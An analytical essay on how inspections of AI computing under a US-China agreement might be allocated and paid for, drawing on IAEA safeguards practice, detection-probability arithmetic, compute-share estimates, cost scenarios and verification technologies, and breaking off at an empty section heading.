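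### How the IAEA tailors inspection to each country

From the late 1980s the IAEA planned its inspections of declared plants under rules called the Safeguards Criteria. For each type of plant, the rules specified how often inspectors should come and how much they should check, depending on the amount and type of nuclear material. They set a target of a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with higher targets for material that could go straight into a weapon. Inspectors had to be able to detect the loss of such material within one month, or within three if it was still in highly radioactive spent fuel. For material that needed more processing, they had a year. The IAEA assumed in these rules that any state might be able to make a weapon from what it diverted, so inspections varied little from country to country for the same type of plant and material.

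The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes these rules and the method that the Secretariat, the agency's staff, wanted to develop further. Under the state-level concept, a term the Secretariat has used since 2004, inspectors consider a country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole. They first list every technically plausible way the country could get material for a bomb. For example, it could take spent fuel from a declared reactor, secretly separate the plutonium in a shielded laboratory at a research reactor, and turn it into metal.

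The staff then set an objective for each step, such as detecting missing spent fuel, and rank the objectives. An objective ranks higher if the country has the technology for that step, if the material is close to usable in a weapon, or if the objective covers several routes at once. The ranking determines how often inspectors visit and how much they do. The plan also reflects six "State-specific factors", including the quality of the country's own nuclear accounting, how well the country cooperates, and the agency's experience of working there.

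By August 2014 the IAEA had such tailored plans for 53 states. All of them had accepted extra access for inspectors, and the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in any of them, so it had reduced some inspections there. The Secretariat had good reason to look for savings, because in five years the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 14 per cent and the number of facilities and other locations had grown by 136. By June 2022, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023), the agency had approved plans for 133 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all peaceful nuclear activities, and for one state with a voluntary offer agreement.

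Tailoring inspections to each country does not make up for a weak agreement, however. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, an inspection plan covers only material in the facilities the IAEA has selected, regardless of what the country could do with its other material. In *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”*, Findlay (2025) expects new nuclear plants in those states to add little to the agency's work because it has less responsibility there. The state-level approach therefore mainly changes inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons.

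### Russia's objection and the Secretariat's reply

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), many governments had questions about the concept when the Secretariat presented it to the IAEA's board in 2013. They asked which states it would apply to, whether the agency could check all the information it would need, and whether the agency's investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use elsewhere. Brazil asked the General Conference to stress that the Secretariat must keep strictly to the rights and obligations in each state's agreement, according to an IAEA (2014) committee record.

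Russia made the most detailed objection. Grigory Berdennikov, who led its delegation at a symposium in Vienna in October 2014, argued that the old criteria were hard to politicise because the type of plant and the amount of material determined the inspections in advance. He said the new approach risked making the IAEA "an instrument for political pressure against certain countries" (Berdennikov, 2014, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He called two of the six factors, cooperation and the agency's experience in the country, subjective because they rested on the Secretariat's own opinion. He found a third, the country's nuclear industry and "related technical capabilities", so vague that almost anything could count.

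Berdennikov also objected to tips from outsiders, because interested parties might make false allegations to pressure a state, and intelligence services might use the agency to check their own information. He wanted the Secretariat to disclose the source of any information it had not gathered through its own inspections, and to defend that information openly before the board.

The Secretariat had already answered much of this in August. It promised to use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement and to create no new rights or obligations. Its analysis of how a country could get a bomb would consider the country's technical abilities and would not judge its intentions. It wrote that the aim was to improve inspection within each state, "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another". Berdennikov welcomed these assurances but wanted an exhaustive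 list of factors. In September the General Conference added that a state must agree to the practical arrangements for any new measures on its territory. According to the IAEA, the conference was still citing the Secretariat's 2014 clarifications a decade later.

Russia was right that cooperation is partly a matter of opinion. An inspector may see a delayed visa as obstruction, while the government may call it routine paperwork. But the Secretariat had also developed the old criteria, and choosing 50 rather than 90 per cent for some type of material took judgement too. The advantage of the old rules was that a government could read them in advance and see that they applied to its neighbours. Russia's objection mattered more for countries such as Iran than for Russia itself, where the IAEA was inspecting only one storage facility in 2022.

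The Secretariat's promise not to shift effort between groups of states is harder to accept. If the agency has a fixed budget and uses fewer inspector-days in Japan, it can use the days it saves in another country, and that is much of the reason for saving them. The Secretariat could keep its promise by using those days to inspect new plants in the same group of states, but governments outside the agency would find that hard to check.

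### What a fixed budget buys

As in the earlier example, *n* random visits among *N* sites have an *n*/*N* chance of finding a single violation, provided that no visit misses it. If there are *v* violating sites, inspectors miss the violation only when all their visits go to the *N* − *v* compliant ones. Writing C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* sites out of *N*, the detection probability is

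1 − C(*N* − *v*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

Suppose country A has 600 sites and country B has 100, each country has one violating site, and the budget pays for 60 visits a year.

| Rule for dividing the visits | Visits to A | Visits to B | Chance of catching A | Chance of catching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 30 | 30 | 5% | 30% |
| In proportion to the number of sites | 51 | 9 | 8.5% | 9% |
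| Most violations found per visit | 0 | 60 | 0% | 60% |
| 30 per cent chance for both | 180 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

Dividing the visits in proportion makes the two countries' chances of being caught nearly equal, but both are below 10 per cent. Giving both countries a 30 per cent chance would take 210 visits, or 3.5 times the budget, and all 150 extra visits would be in A.

The third row shows what happens if the inspectorate strictly follows *p* × *h*/*N*. If A and B are equally suspect and a violation would be equally harmful in either, a visit to B is six times as likely to find one, because B has fewer sites. Every visit then goes to B, and A can cheat without being inspected. If inspectors thought A more than six times as likely as B to cheat, they would send every visit to A instead, and B could cheat. Any such rule has to keep some chance of a visit at every site, because a government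 that can predict where inspectors will not go can put its violation there.

These results depend on each country having one violating site. If 1 per cent of sites in each country broke the rules, A would have six violating sites and B one. Thirty visits to each would then have a 26.6 per cent chance of catching A and a 30 per cent chance of catching B, so equal visits would be close to fair. The assumption of a fixed percentage might suit a rule about everyday conduct, such as accurate record-keeping. It fits a cap on training runs less well, because a forbidden run needs the same amount of computing whether the country has 100 sites or 600.

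Allocating visits by the size of sites works better than dividing them equally or proportionally between countries. Suppose that only 30 of A's sites and 10 of B's are big enough to host a forbidden run on their own. With 27 visits to A's large sites and nine to B's, inspectors would have the same 90 per cent chance of catching such a run in either country, which is the highest level in the IAEA's criteria. They would still have 24 visits for the 660 small sites. In all, A would receive 48 visits and B would receive 12.

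A developer could respond by moving the run to small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical. If inspectors made 21 of the remaining visits in A and three in B, a run confined to one small site would have less than a 4 per cent chance of discovery. A run spread over 20 small sites would have about a 53 per cent chance in either country, because inspectors could discover it at any of them. The 53 per cent figure holds only if inspectors can recognise a fragment of a training run, which may be difficult.

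### Visits that miss things, and violations that end

An inspector who visits the violating site may still miss the violation. If the inspector notices it with probability *q*, the chance of catching a single violation falls to *q* × *n*/*N*. When *q* is one half, giving each country a 30 per cent chance of being caught would take 420 visits, and even visiting every site once would catch only half the violations.

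Inspectors also return each year. If they draw a new random sample each time and the violation continues, the chance of finding it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*t*, where *P* is the chance in a single year. The table shows how both points affect the results of the equal split of 30 visits each.

| Situation | Chance of catching A | Chance of catching B |
|---|---|---|
| One year, every visit succeeds | 5% | 30% |
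| One year, half of visits succeed | 2.5% | 15% |
| Five years, every visit succeeds | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| Five years, half of visits succeed | 11.9% | 55.6% |
| Violation lasting three months, every visit succeeds | 1.25% | 7.5% |

Inspectors become much more likely to find a permanent violation, such as an illegal store of chips, as time passes. Time helps much less with a three-month training run, because only about a quarter of a year's visits would take place during the run. An agreement that relied on visits alone would therefore detect such a run only about a quarter as often as the annual figures suggest, in either country. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would need records that the developer could not erase.

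The quality of visits may differ between countries too. If A lets inspectors examine the chips while B keeps them in a meeting room, *q* might be 1 in A and one sixth in B. Thirty visits to each would then give inspectors the same 5 per cent chance of catching each country, but only because B had made its visits less useful.

### American and Chinese shares of computing

According to the best recent estimates, the United States has far more AI computing than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips had gone since 2022. In its October 2026 estimate, 72 per cent of the compute had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. The gap seems to be widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the US share of new compute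 at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

The American and Chinese shares of the world's AI compute depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent and five American companies owned over 70 per cent. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that China's share in the same database is about 11 per cent when measured in electrical power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an older dataset of 500 machines, attributed about 75 per cent of their total performance to the United States and 15 per cent to China.

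Counting sites gives another ratio. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States in 2025, and La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which reports figures from the same index, gives 449 for China. Totals this large probably include many ordinary data centres with few AI chips. The next table divides 60 visits between the two countries in proportion to each of these measures.

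| Measure | United States | China | Visits to the United States | Visits to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, chips supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 53 | 7 |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% | just over 5% | 56 | 4 |
| Performance of supercomputers in the 2025 dataset | about 75% | 15% | 50 | 10 |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 55 | 5 |

China would receive between four and ten visits, compared with 30 under an equal split. The definition of a site matters as much as the measure, because negotiators could use it to change the chance of detection about tenfold without changing the number of visits. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that in 2023 China had 633 hyperscale and large data centres but only 60 "intelligent computing" centres. With seven visits and one violating site, the chance of detection would be 1.1 per cent if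 all 633 counted as sites and 11.7 per cent if only the 60 did.

Outsiders also know much less about China. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the information is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including chips it reached remotely in other countries, but described the figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten. The five largest American data centres on Epoch AI's November list add up to the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s.

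Some of China's chips are there illegally, and a government may be reluctant to declare them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median would fill about eight sites the size of the one in Inner Mongolia. Visits to declared sites cannot catch a training run at an undeclared one, so none of the ways of dividing visits in these tables would help. An inspectorate would have to reserve part of its budget to follow up satellite images, sales records and tips.

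### What each government would probably ask for

The United States would gain more than China from an equal number of visits to each country. It has more sites, so each would face a smaller chance of inspection, while American officials would learn a good deal about Chinese sites. American negotiators could also tell audiences at home that equal numbers mean equal treatment. China would do better with visits in proportion to compute, or with an equal chance of detection, because most inspections would then take place in the United States. A Chinese negotiator could argue that the country with more chips should receive more inspections.

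The two governments might swap arguments about the burden of inspection. American officials could complain that 53 visits a year would disrupt their companies far more than seven would disrupt China's. China could reply that both countries would receive about the same number of visits per unit of computing. If both countries received equal numbers of visits, China could complain that its industry had to host as many inspectors as an industry seven times its size.

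Each side could point to a real danger in the other country, so comparing risks would not settle which country should be inspected more. China could cite the enormous American data centres, where a forbidden run would be easiest to carry out. The United States could cite smuggled chips and the lack of public information about Chinese sites. Epoch AI can study American data centres from permits and satellite images, so inspectors might need fewer visits there than in a country that publishes less. Openness would then reduce a country's share of inspections, which might encourage both governments to publish more.

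Someone would still have to decide how to weigh size against secrecy. The IAEA's Secretariat makes such judgements, and most of the countries it inspects cannot veto them. An agreement led by the United States and China would give both a veto, so Russia's complaint about subjectivity would carry much more force. The two governments would find it easier to accept a formula based on things both could check, such as each site's chip count and power supply, than a score for cooperation. But a published formula lets a violator work out which sites inspectors are least likely to visit, and a formula based on declared chips would assign no visits to hidden ones. A formula based on each country's share of compute would also need regular revision. If the United States' share of new chips kept rising as it did between 2024 and 2026, an allocation fixed when the agreement was signed would soon give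 American sites fewer visits than the formula required.

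## What inspecting AI computing would cost

A limited budget forces inspectors to choose between countries only if it cannot cover every site that needs inspecting. For AI, that depends on how many sites an agreement covers, how often inspectors visit each one, and how much of the work machines can do. A 2023 estimate put the cost of inspecting AI computing at roughly that of nuclear safeguards. The estimate fits 2026 figures well if the rules cover only the largest data centres, but poorly if they also cover sites with only a few dozen chips.

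### Baker's comparison with nuclear safeguards

The estimate comes from Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Mauricio Baker wrote it mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team and was later the first author of the RAND working paper on AI verification. He assumed that AI chips would have built-in mechanisms to help verify their use, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors would check that declared chips were present and unaltered. Baker compared three physical quantities with the IAEA's work but did not estimate the price of an inspection.

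| Measure | IAEA safeguards | Inspection of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | Enough to cover at most 100 to 1,000 large data centres |
| Items examined a year | 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| Output lost to inspections, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

Estimates at the time put the number of large data centres between 100 and 1,000, and presumably far fewer held advanced AI chips. Even with 1,000 sites, an agency that made as many inspections as the IAEA could have visited each one almost three times. Chip factories would add few sites, since the leading manufacturers each reported fewer than 20 modern ones.

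For the second line, Baker started from the 25,000 seals that the IAEA had checked. He then assumed that its inspectors took a full inventory at 80 per cent of 700 nuclear facilities and examined 250 items at each, which adds 140,000. To work out how many chips inspectors would have to examine, he used the formula

*F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*),

where *N* is the total number of chips, *M* is the number a violator would need, *p* is the detection probability and *F* is the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the check. He set *p* at 90 per cent and *F* at one. A violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and he supposed that the world had 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed. If a violator needs 100,000 of them, each chip picked at random has a 1 in 25,000 chance of belonging to the violation, and about 58,000 picks give a 90 per cent chance of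 finding one.

The third line measures disruption. Nuclear power accounted for 0.4 per cent of the world economy, and Baker assumed that inspections cost each plant two days of output a year, so the loss was 0.4 per cent × 2/365, or about 0.002 per cent of world output. To detect a violation involving 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine 0.023 per cent of all chips. If each examination put 100 chips out of use for a day, the loss would be 0.023 per cent × 100/365, or 0.006 per cent. That figure is far too high as a share of today's economy, because Baker deliberately treated AI chips as if they produced all of the world's output.

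Baker concluded that inspecting AI chips would cost less than IAEA inspections or roughly the same, by which he meant less than ten times as much. He warned that these were extremely rough approximations. The estimate covers only the inspections, not the cost of building the mechanisms into the chips and running them. It also assumes that inspectors can check a chip factory's output without stopping production. If they can't, he says, costs could be much higher.

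### The same calculation for 2026

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that 86 sites held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which is a better starting point than the old range of 100 to 1,000. Inspecting each site once a month would take 1,032 visits a year, about a third of the IAEA's number in Baker's comparison.

The IAEA's accounts can be used to estimate the cost of a visit. Dividing the agency's proposed 2026 safeguards budget of €172.4 million by its roughly 3,000 field activities in 2024 gives about €57,000 per activity, including a share of the cost of laboratories, analysis and head office. At that rate, and at one dollar to the euro, monthly visits to the 86 sites would cost $59 million a year. If the higher pay of AI engineers tripled the cost of a visit, the total would be $176 million, about the same as the IAEA's safeguards budget.

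The number of chips to examine depends on the world total, which is uncertain. This estimate assumes a total of 30 million H100-equivalents, about six times what the five largest American sites hold, with 44 per cent of them, or 13.2 million, at the 86 sites. If a violation takes 10,000 chips for a year, Baker's formula gives about 3,000 chips to examine, or three per visit. A developer who wanted to finish in three months would need four times as many chips at once. Inspectors would then have to take a sample every quarter, but each could be a quarter of the size, so the yearly total would barely change.

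If inspectors examined 3,000 chips a year and each examination stopped 100 chips for a day, 300,000 chip-days would be lost annually. An H100 bought for $31,000 and used for four years costs about $21 a day. At $25 a day, including electricity, the disruption would cost less than $8 million a year.

Visits and disruption would together cost about $184 million, a quarter of what a 0.1 per cent levy on the four largest American companies' capital spending would raise. For inspections of this scope, a shortage of money would hardly justify inspecting one country less than the other. But the 86 sites hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. Checking a few chips each month would show only that the hardware was in place and intact, and finding out what the chips were computing would cost extra.

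### How scope drives the cost

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would bring far smaller clusters under monitoring, and its inspections would be more intensive. Scher and colleagues call for continuous verification with resident inspectors, which may also include tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and controls on the chips.

To estimate the effect on cost, suppose the computing power outside the 86 sites is divided among 500 sites averaging 20,000 H100-equivalents, 1,700 averaging 3,000, 5,000 averaging 300 and 10,000 averaging 30. This division is an assumption, chosen to add up to the 30 million total and to reflect Scher and colleagues' view that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips. The table shows the cost of inspecting these sites in two ways. The first is a monthly visit at $57,000. The second is to keep one American and one Chinese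 inspector on site around the clock, which takes about ten people per site after allowing for shifts and holidays. Each person costs $200,000 a year, a figure between IAEA and industry pay.

| Smallest cluster covered | Sites | Share of computing power | Monthly visits, per year | Permanent presence, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 86 sites only | 86 | 44% | $59 million | $0.17 billion |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 586 | 77% | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
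| 1,000 | 2,286 | 94% | $1.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 100 | 7,286 | 99% | $5.0 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 16 | 17,286 | 100% | $11.8 billion | $34.6 billion |

On these assumptions, inspecting the last 1 per cent of computing power accounts for well over half the cost. In practice, inspectors would spend less time on a cluster of 30 chips than on one of 300,000. If they visited the smallest clusters once a year instead of once a month, the cost of visits in the bottom row would fall from $11.8 billion to about $5.6 billion, which is still more than 30 times the IAEA's safeguards budget.

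Scher and colleagues want to cover small clusters because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Missing one per cent of 30 million chips would leave 300,000 unmonitored, and about 32 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in a year. Small clusters are also harder to find. Under the timeline in the draft's supporting analysis, governments would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but would have two years to find the rest.

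Baker's formula also implies that a lower limit requires more inspection. When a violation takes many chips (*M*) but only a small part of the total, inspectors must examine about 2.3/*M* of all chips for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, whatever the total. That is one chip in 4,300 if a violation takes 10,000 chips, and one in 14 if it takes 32. At the latter rate, with 30 million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 2.2 million a year, 13 times as many items as in Baker's IAEA figure. His conclusion that AI inspection would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's therefore does not hold for a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, at least if inspectors rely on examining chips by hand.

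The scope of inspection may also grow after an agreement is signed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a rule that covered clusters of 10,000 chips would have to cover clusters of about 1,100 two years later to offer the same protection. In the table, lowering the limit that far roughly quadruples the number of sites. The draft's ban on some AI research is partly meant to stop this decline in required computing, so it would also help hold down the cost of inspection.

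An inspectorate could run short of staff before it runs short of money. A permanent presence at the 586 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 5,860 people, whereas the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The draft agreement would place personnel at the major data centres from the first day, so someone would have to pay to recruit and train them before it took effect and had a regular budget.

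### Clauses that move costs to the host

The MIRI draft's fifth article limits the number of places that inspectors must watch. A country may not spread its AI chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it must consolidate them further if the agreement's technical body asks. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

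In the example above, clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents hold a total of 1.8 million H100-equivalents at 15,000 addresses. If their owners moved them into 18 sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, the yearly cost of keeping inspectors permanently at every site would fall from $34.6 billion to $4.6 billion. Moving the 1,700 medium-sized clusters into another 51 sites would reduce it to $1.3 billion. Consolidation would therefore reduce the draft's cost more than any plausible saving on salaries or flights.

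However, much of that saving is a cost shifted to others. Owners would have to move their equipment, and the receiving sites might need new buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them. Buying all 1.8 million chips at the 2025 price would cost about $56 billion, which is more than the cost of a year and a half of the inspections it was meant to replace, so governments would probably prefer subsidies. The country with more scattered computing would bear more of these costs. If that country were the United States or China, it could refuse, because each could veto the technical body's decisions.

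Another clause requires sites to be accessible to inspectors. The draft suggests, for example, that a team should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Such a rule lets inspectors use commercial airlines and spend less time travelling. A team that works 200 days a year and spends one day on each inspection can make 100 inspections a year if the journey from the airport takes half a day each way, but only 28 if it takes three days each way. The rule would matter most for remote sites, which developers may choose for their cheap power.

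Other parts of the draft would add work. Each country would have to update its chip register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which inspectors could observe. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had arranged to certify their destruction.

The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off their chips if the technical body decided that it couldn't verify how they were being used. Inspectors or other approved methods would then have to confirm that the chips stayed off. Chip factories would similarly have to stop making AI chips wherever monitoring was not in place. By contrast, American nuclear plants kept running when the IAEA could not afford to inspect them. Under the draft, a shortage of inspectors could leave expensive data centres idle, which would give their owners and governments a strong reason to fund more inspection.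 This incentive would work only if the technical body was willing to order a shutdown and neither government vetoed it.

### How far machines could replace inspectors

Many researchers hope that technology will make each check cheap enough that money hardly matters. Some useful monitoring already costs very little. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools and considered a database of public information one of the easiest to copy. Such a database could include company announcements, patents and shipping records, collected without any government's consent. IAEA analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day updating the agency's own version. Inspectors could use the database to decide where to look, but not to find out what a data centre was computing.

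Four technical checks could do more of the inspectors' work. The table shows what each would cost to set up and to run.

| Check | Paid once | Paid every year | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Adding the feature to chips, setting up reference servers | Running the servers, visiting chips that give doubtful answers | Principle well understood, but not secure enough against a state |
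| Verification hardware added to data centres | Development, devices, installation | Guarding, inspecting and replacing the devices | Pilots on racks of servers |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Building and equipping it under both sides' supervision | Power, security, staff from both sides | Still a proposal |
| Recomputing samples of declared work | Software, systems for keeping records | Storage, computing time, investigating mismatches | Shown for a small model, with a pilot on one rack |

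A location check times how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. The reply also proves the chip's identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow the chip's location to a general area. Once the chips support location checks, checking millions costs little more than checking a few.

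*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) noted that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, but that location checks would likely need better chip security. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of that work still called for better protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that robust controls on chips would take another two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then need time to produce secure chips, or owners would need time to add the controls to old ones.

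Verification hardware elsewhere in the data centre could arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues think it might take as little as several months of focused work to produce and deploy, because it can be simpler than an AI chip and does not need the most advanced factories. One design is a network tap, which observes traffic to and from the servers and records short digital fingerprints of it. The inspecting party receives only the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data. The inspecting party later picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must produce the matching data in a secure environment, where a computer checks it against the rules.

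The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that verification hardware should cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the equipment it monitors. These are targets for what companies and governments might accept, and the real cost could be lower or higher. At about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in the 86 sites would be worth roughly $410 billion. Verification hardware for these chips would cost $4.1 billion at 1 per cent and $41 billion at 10 per cent.

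If the devices lasted five years, they would cost $0.8 billion to $8 billion a year, at least four times the $0.17 billion for permanent inspectors at the same sites. The hardware might therefore not save money at the largest data centres, but it could reveal what the chips were doing without showing a rival's engineers the underlying data.

Devices would be cheaper than resident inspectors at small sites, because the cost of devices depends mainly on the number of chips, while the cost of inspectors depends mainly on the number of sites. In the example, a permanent presence costs $2 million a year per site. Devices priced at 1 per cent of the chips' value cost about $62 a year per chip, so they would be cheaper at any site with fewer than about 32,000 H100-equivalents. At 10 per cent, the break-even point would be about 3,200. The real saving would be smaller, because the draft also assumes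 that cameras, sensors or guards will protect the devices while they are in use.

Checking declared work takes only a small fraction of the original computing time, because a random sample is enough. The owner keeps a record of what its chips computed, and a trusted computer repeats the sampled work to see whether the results match. If one record in 1,000 is false, about 2,300 samples give a 90 per cent chance of including at least one false record, whether the data centre has a million records or a billion. Storing the records could cost more than repeating the sampled work.

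The results have to match exactly, or inspectors will waste time on harmless differences. AI chips can give slightly different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order. The same working draft reports an exact re-run of a small language model, but using software its developer had not yet made efficient. The two governments would also need to agree on how to investigate a mismatch, because an equipment fault and a violation could look alike at first.

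A cryptographic alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, would let the owner prove that a calculation was correct without handing over the data, but it is still slow. In one test cited in the draft, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a chip that could do the original calculation in less than a second.

Without such proofs, the sample has to be recomputed somewhere that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked data centre, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together without either seeing the other's data. One shared building would cost less to guard than many small ones, but secret data would have to travel to it. The alternative is a small checking facility at each monitored site, which would keep the data on site but create more places to secure. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure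 "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues listed a realistic plan for building it among the research still needed.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler check that would restrict how data moves between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might keep fast connections with one another but have only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The group could still answer users' questions with an existing model, but the slow connection would prevent it from taking part efficiently in a large training run. The check could use slightly modified existing equipment and would not require access to the owner's code. Inspectors would still have to monitor the connections, and the owner would lose some flexibility in how it used the chips.

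### Who funds the research

The savings from these checks depend on research that someone must fund first. Public and private efforts have begun, but the pilots are tiny compared with a data centre. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after July 2026 by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot of network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test facility that the startup Lucid Computing runs on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to break the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

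More government money could follow. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In response, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a verification consortium of government and industry, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The consortium would arrange test facilities and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropists would pay for prizes, and two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would set up their own programmes. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which would cover all of CAISI's work, not just verification. These are only recommendations, and the money may not be available.

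If the United States paid for most of this work, American agencies and companies could end up designing the equipment used to inspect China. The problem is worst for new features inside advanced chips. According to Harack and colleagues, these might require active help from established companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and outsiders can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Each country would therefore have reason to worry that the other's features did more than their makers admitted. IFP's report also recommends extending the American lead in AI, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials, although it proposes preparing verification measures through the two countries' dialogue.

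Supporters of added hardware have a good answer to part of this objection. The devices can be simple enough for both sides to test, or to manufacture together in older factories. The two sides could also avoid having to trust a common supplier. In the working draft's design, each side uses computers from its own supply chain, a third party provides another set, and no result leaves the secure environment until the outputs have been compared. Nuclear arms control offers some precedent for working together on such tools. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites as a model, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

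Independence raises the cost, because three sets of checking computers cost more than one and each side has to pay engineers who understand its own set well enough to defend the result. The United States and China could afford this, but a country with no advanced electronics industry would probably have to rely on another country's equipment, even if it paid its share of the cost.

Under the MIRI draft, the agreement's technical body would lead the development of better monitoring technology, with support from all parties. Until that technology was ready, inspectors would have to do the work in its place, so a party that paid for its own inspectors would have its highest staff costs in the agreement's first years.

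## What happens when the largest payers pay late or choose what to fund

In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told its board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. Its members had agreed on a budget and each knew what it owed, but more than half had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). APLN reports that the United States and China have increasingly paid late, and that Grossi warned the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. Those obligations include the inspections that safeguards agreements require, which had continued through earlier budget squeezes.

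### How the IAEA ran short of cash

The shortage had been building since at least November 2025, when Grossi told the board that late payments had caused a serious liquidity problem, meaning that the agency might not have the cash to pay its bills on time. All EU members had paid in full by then, according to the EU (2025). In May 2026, the EU (2026) put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the IAEA had charged its members for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented. The agency had spent 99.8 per cent of its regular budget in 2025, so it had little left to cover the gap.

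For 2026 the United States and China owe €194.3 million between them, about 44 per cent of the total. If those two paid nothing and every other member paid on time, the agency's money would last until late July. A reserve of three or four weeks would extend that to mid-August, the date Grossi gave. The match is partly luck, because many smaller members were also late, but the calculation shows how much the agency depends on two governments.

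The IAEA keeps a reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to cover such gaps. Its staff have proposed raising the fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the European Union supports this. Talks on the details are due in 2027. One-twelfth of the 2026 budget is about €37 million, which would cover one month of spending, whereas the American contribution covers three.

A similar emergency occurred in September 2023, when members owed more than €200 million. Grossi said that within a month he would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He said that 44 per cent of members were in arrears and that the only comparable case was in 1995. The sum was larger than in May 2026, probably because many members had not yet paid for the current year by September. Payments then came in, and the agency had enough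 cash throughout 2024, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). It was short of cash again by November 2025.

The IAEA was still working in September 2026, so some payments or savings must have kept it running past August, although APLN described the crisis as continuing. There is no public sign that the agency cancelled inspections that year for lack of cash. Its greatest loss of inspection was in Iran, and prompt payment by every member would not have prevented it. The agency stopped all field checks there in February 2026 because of military conflict, and by June it had returned only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to the IAEA (2026). It had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025.

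### Budgets that rise only with prices, or not at all

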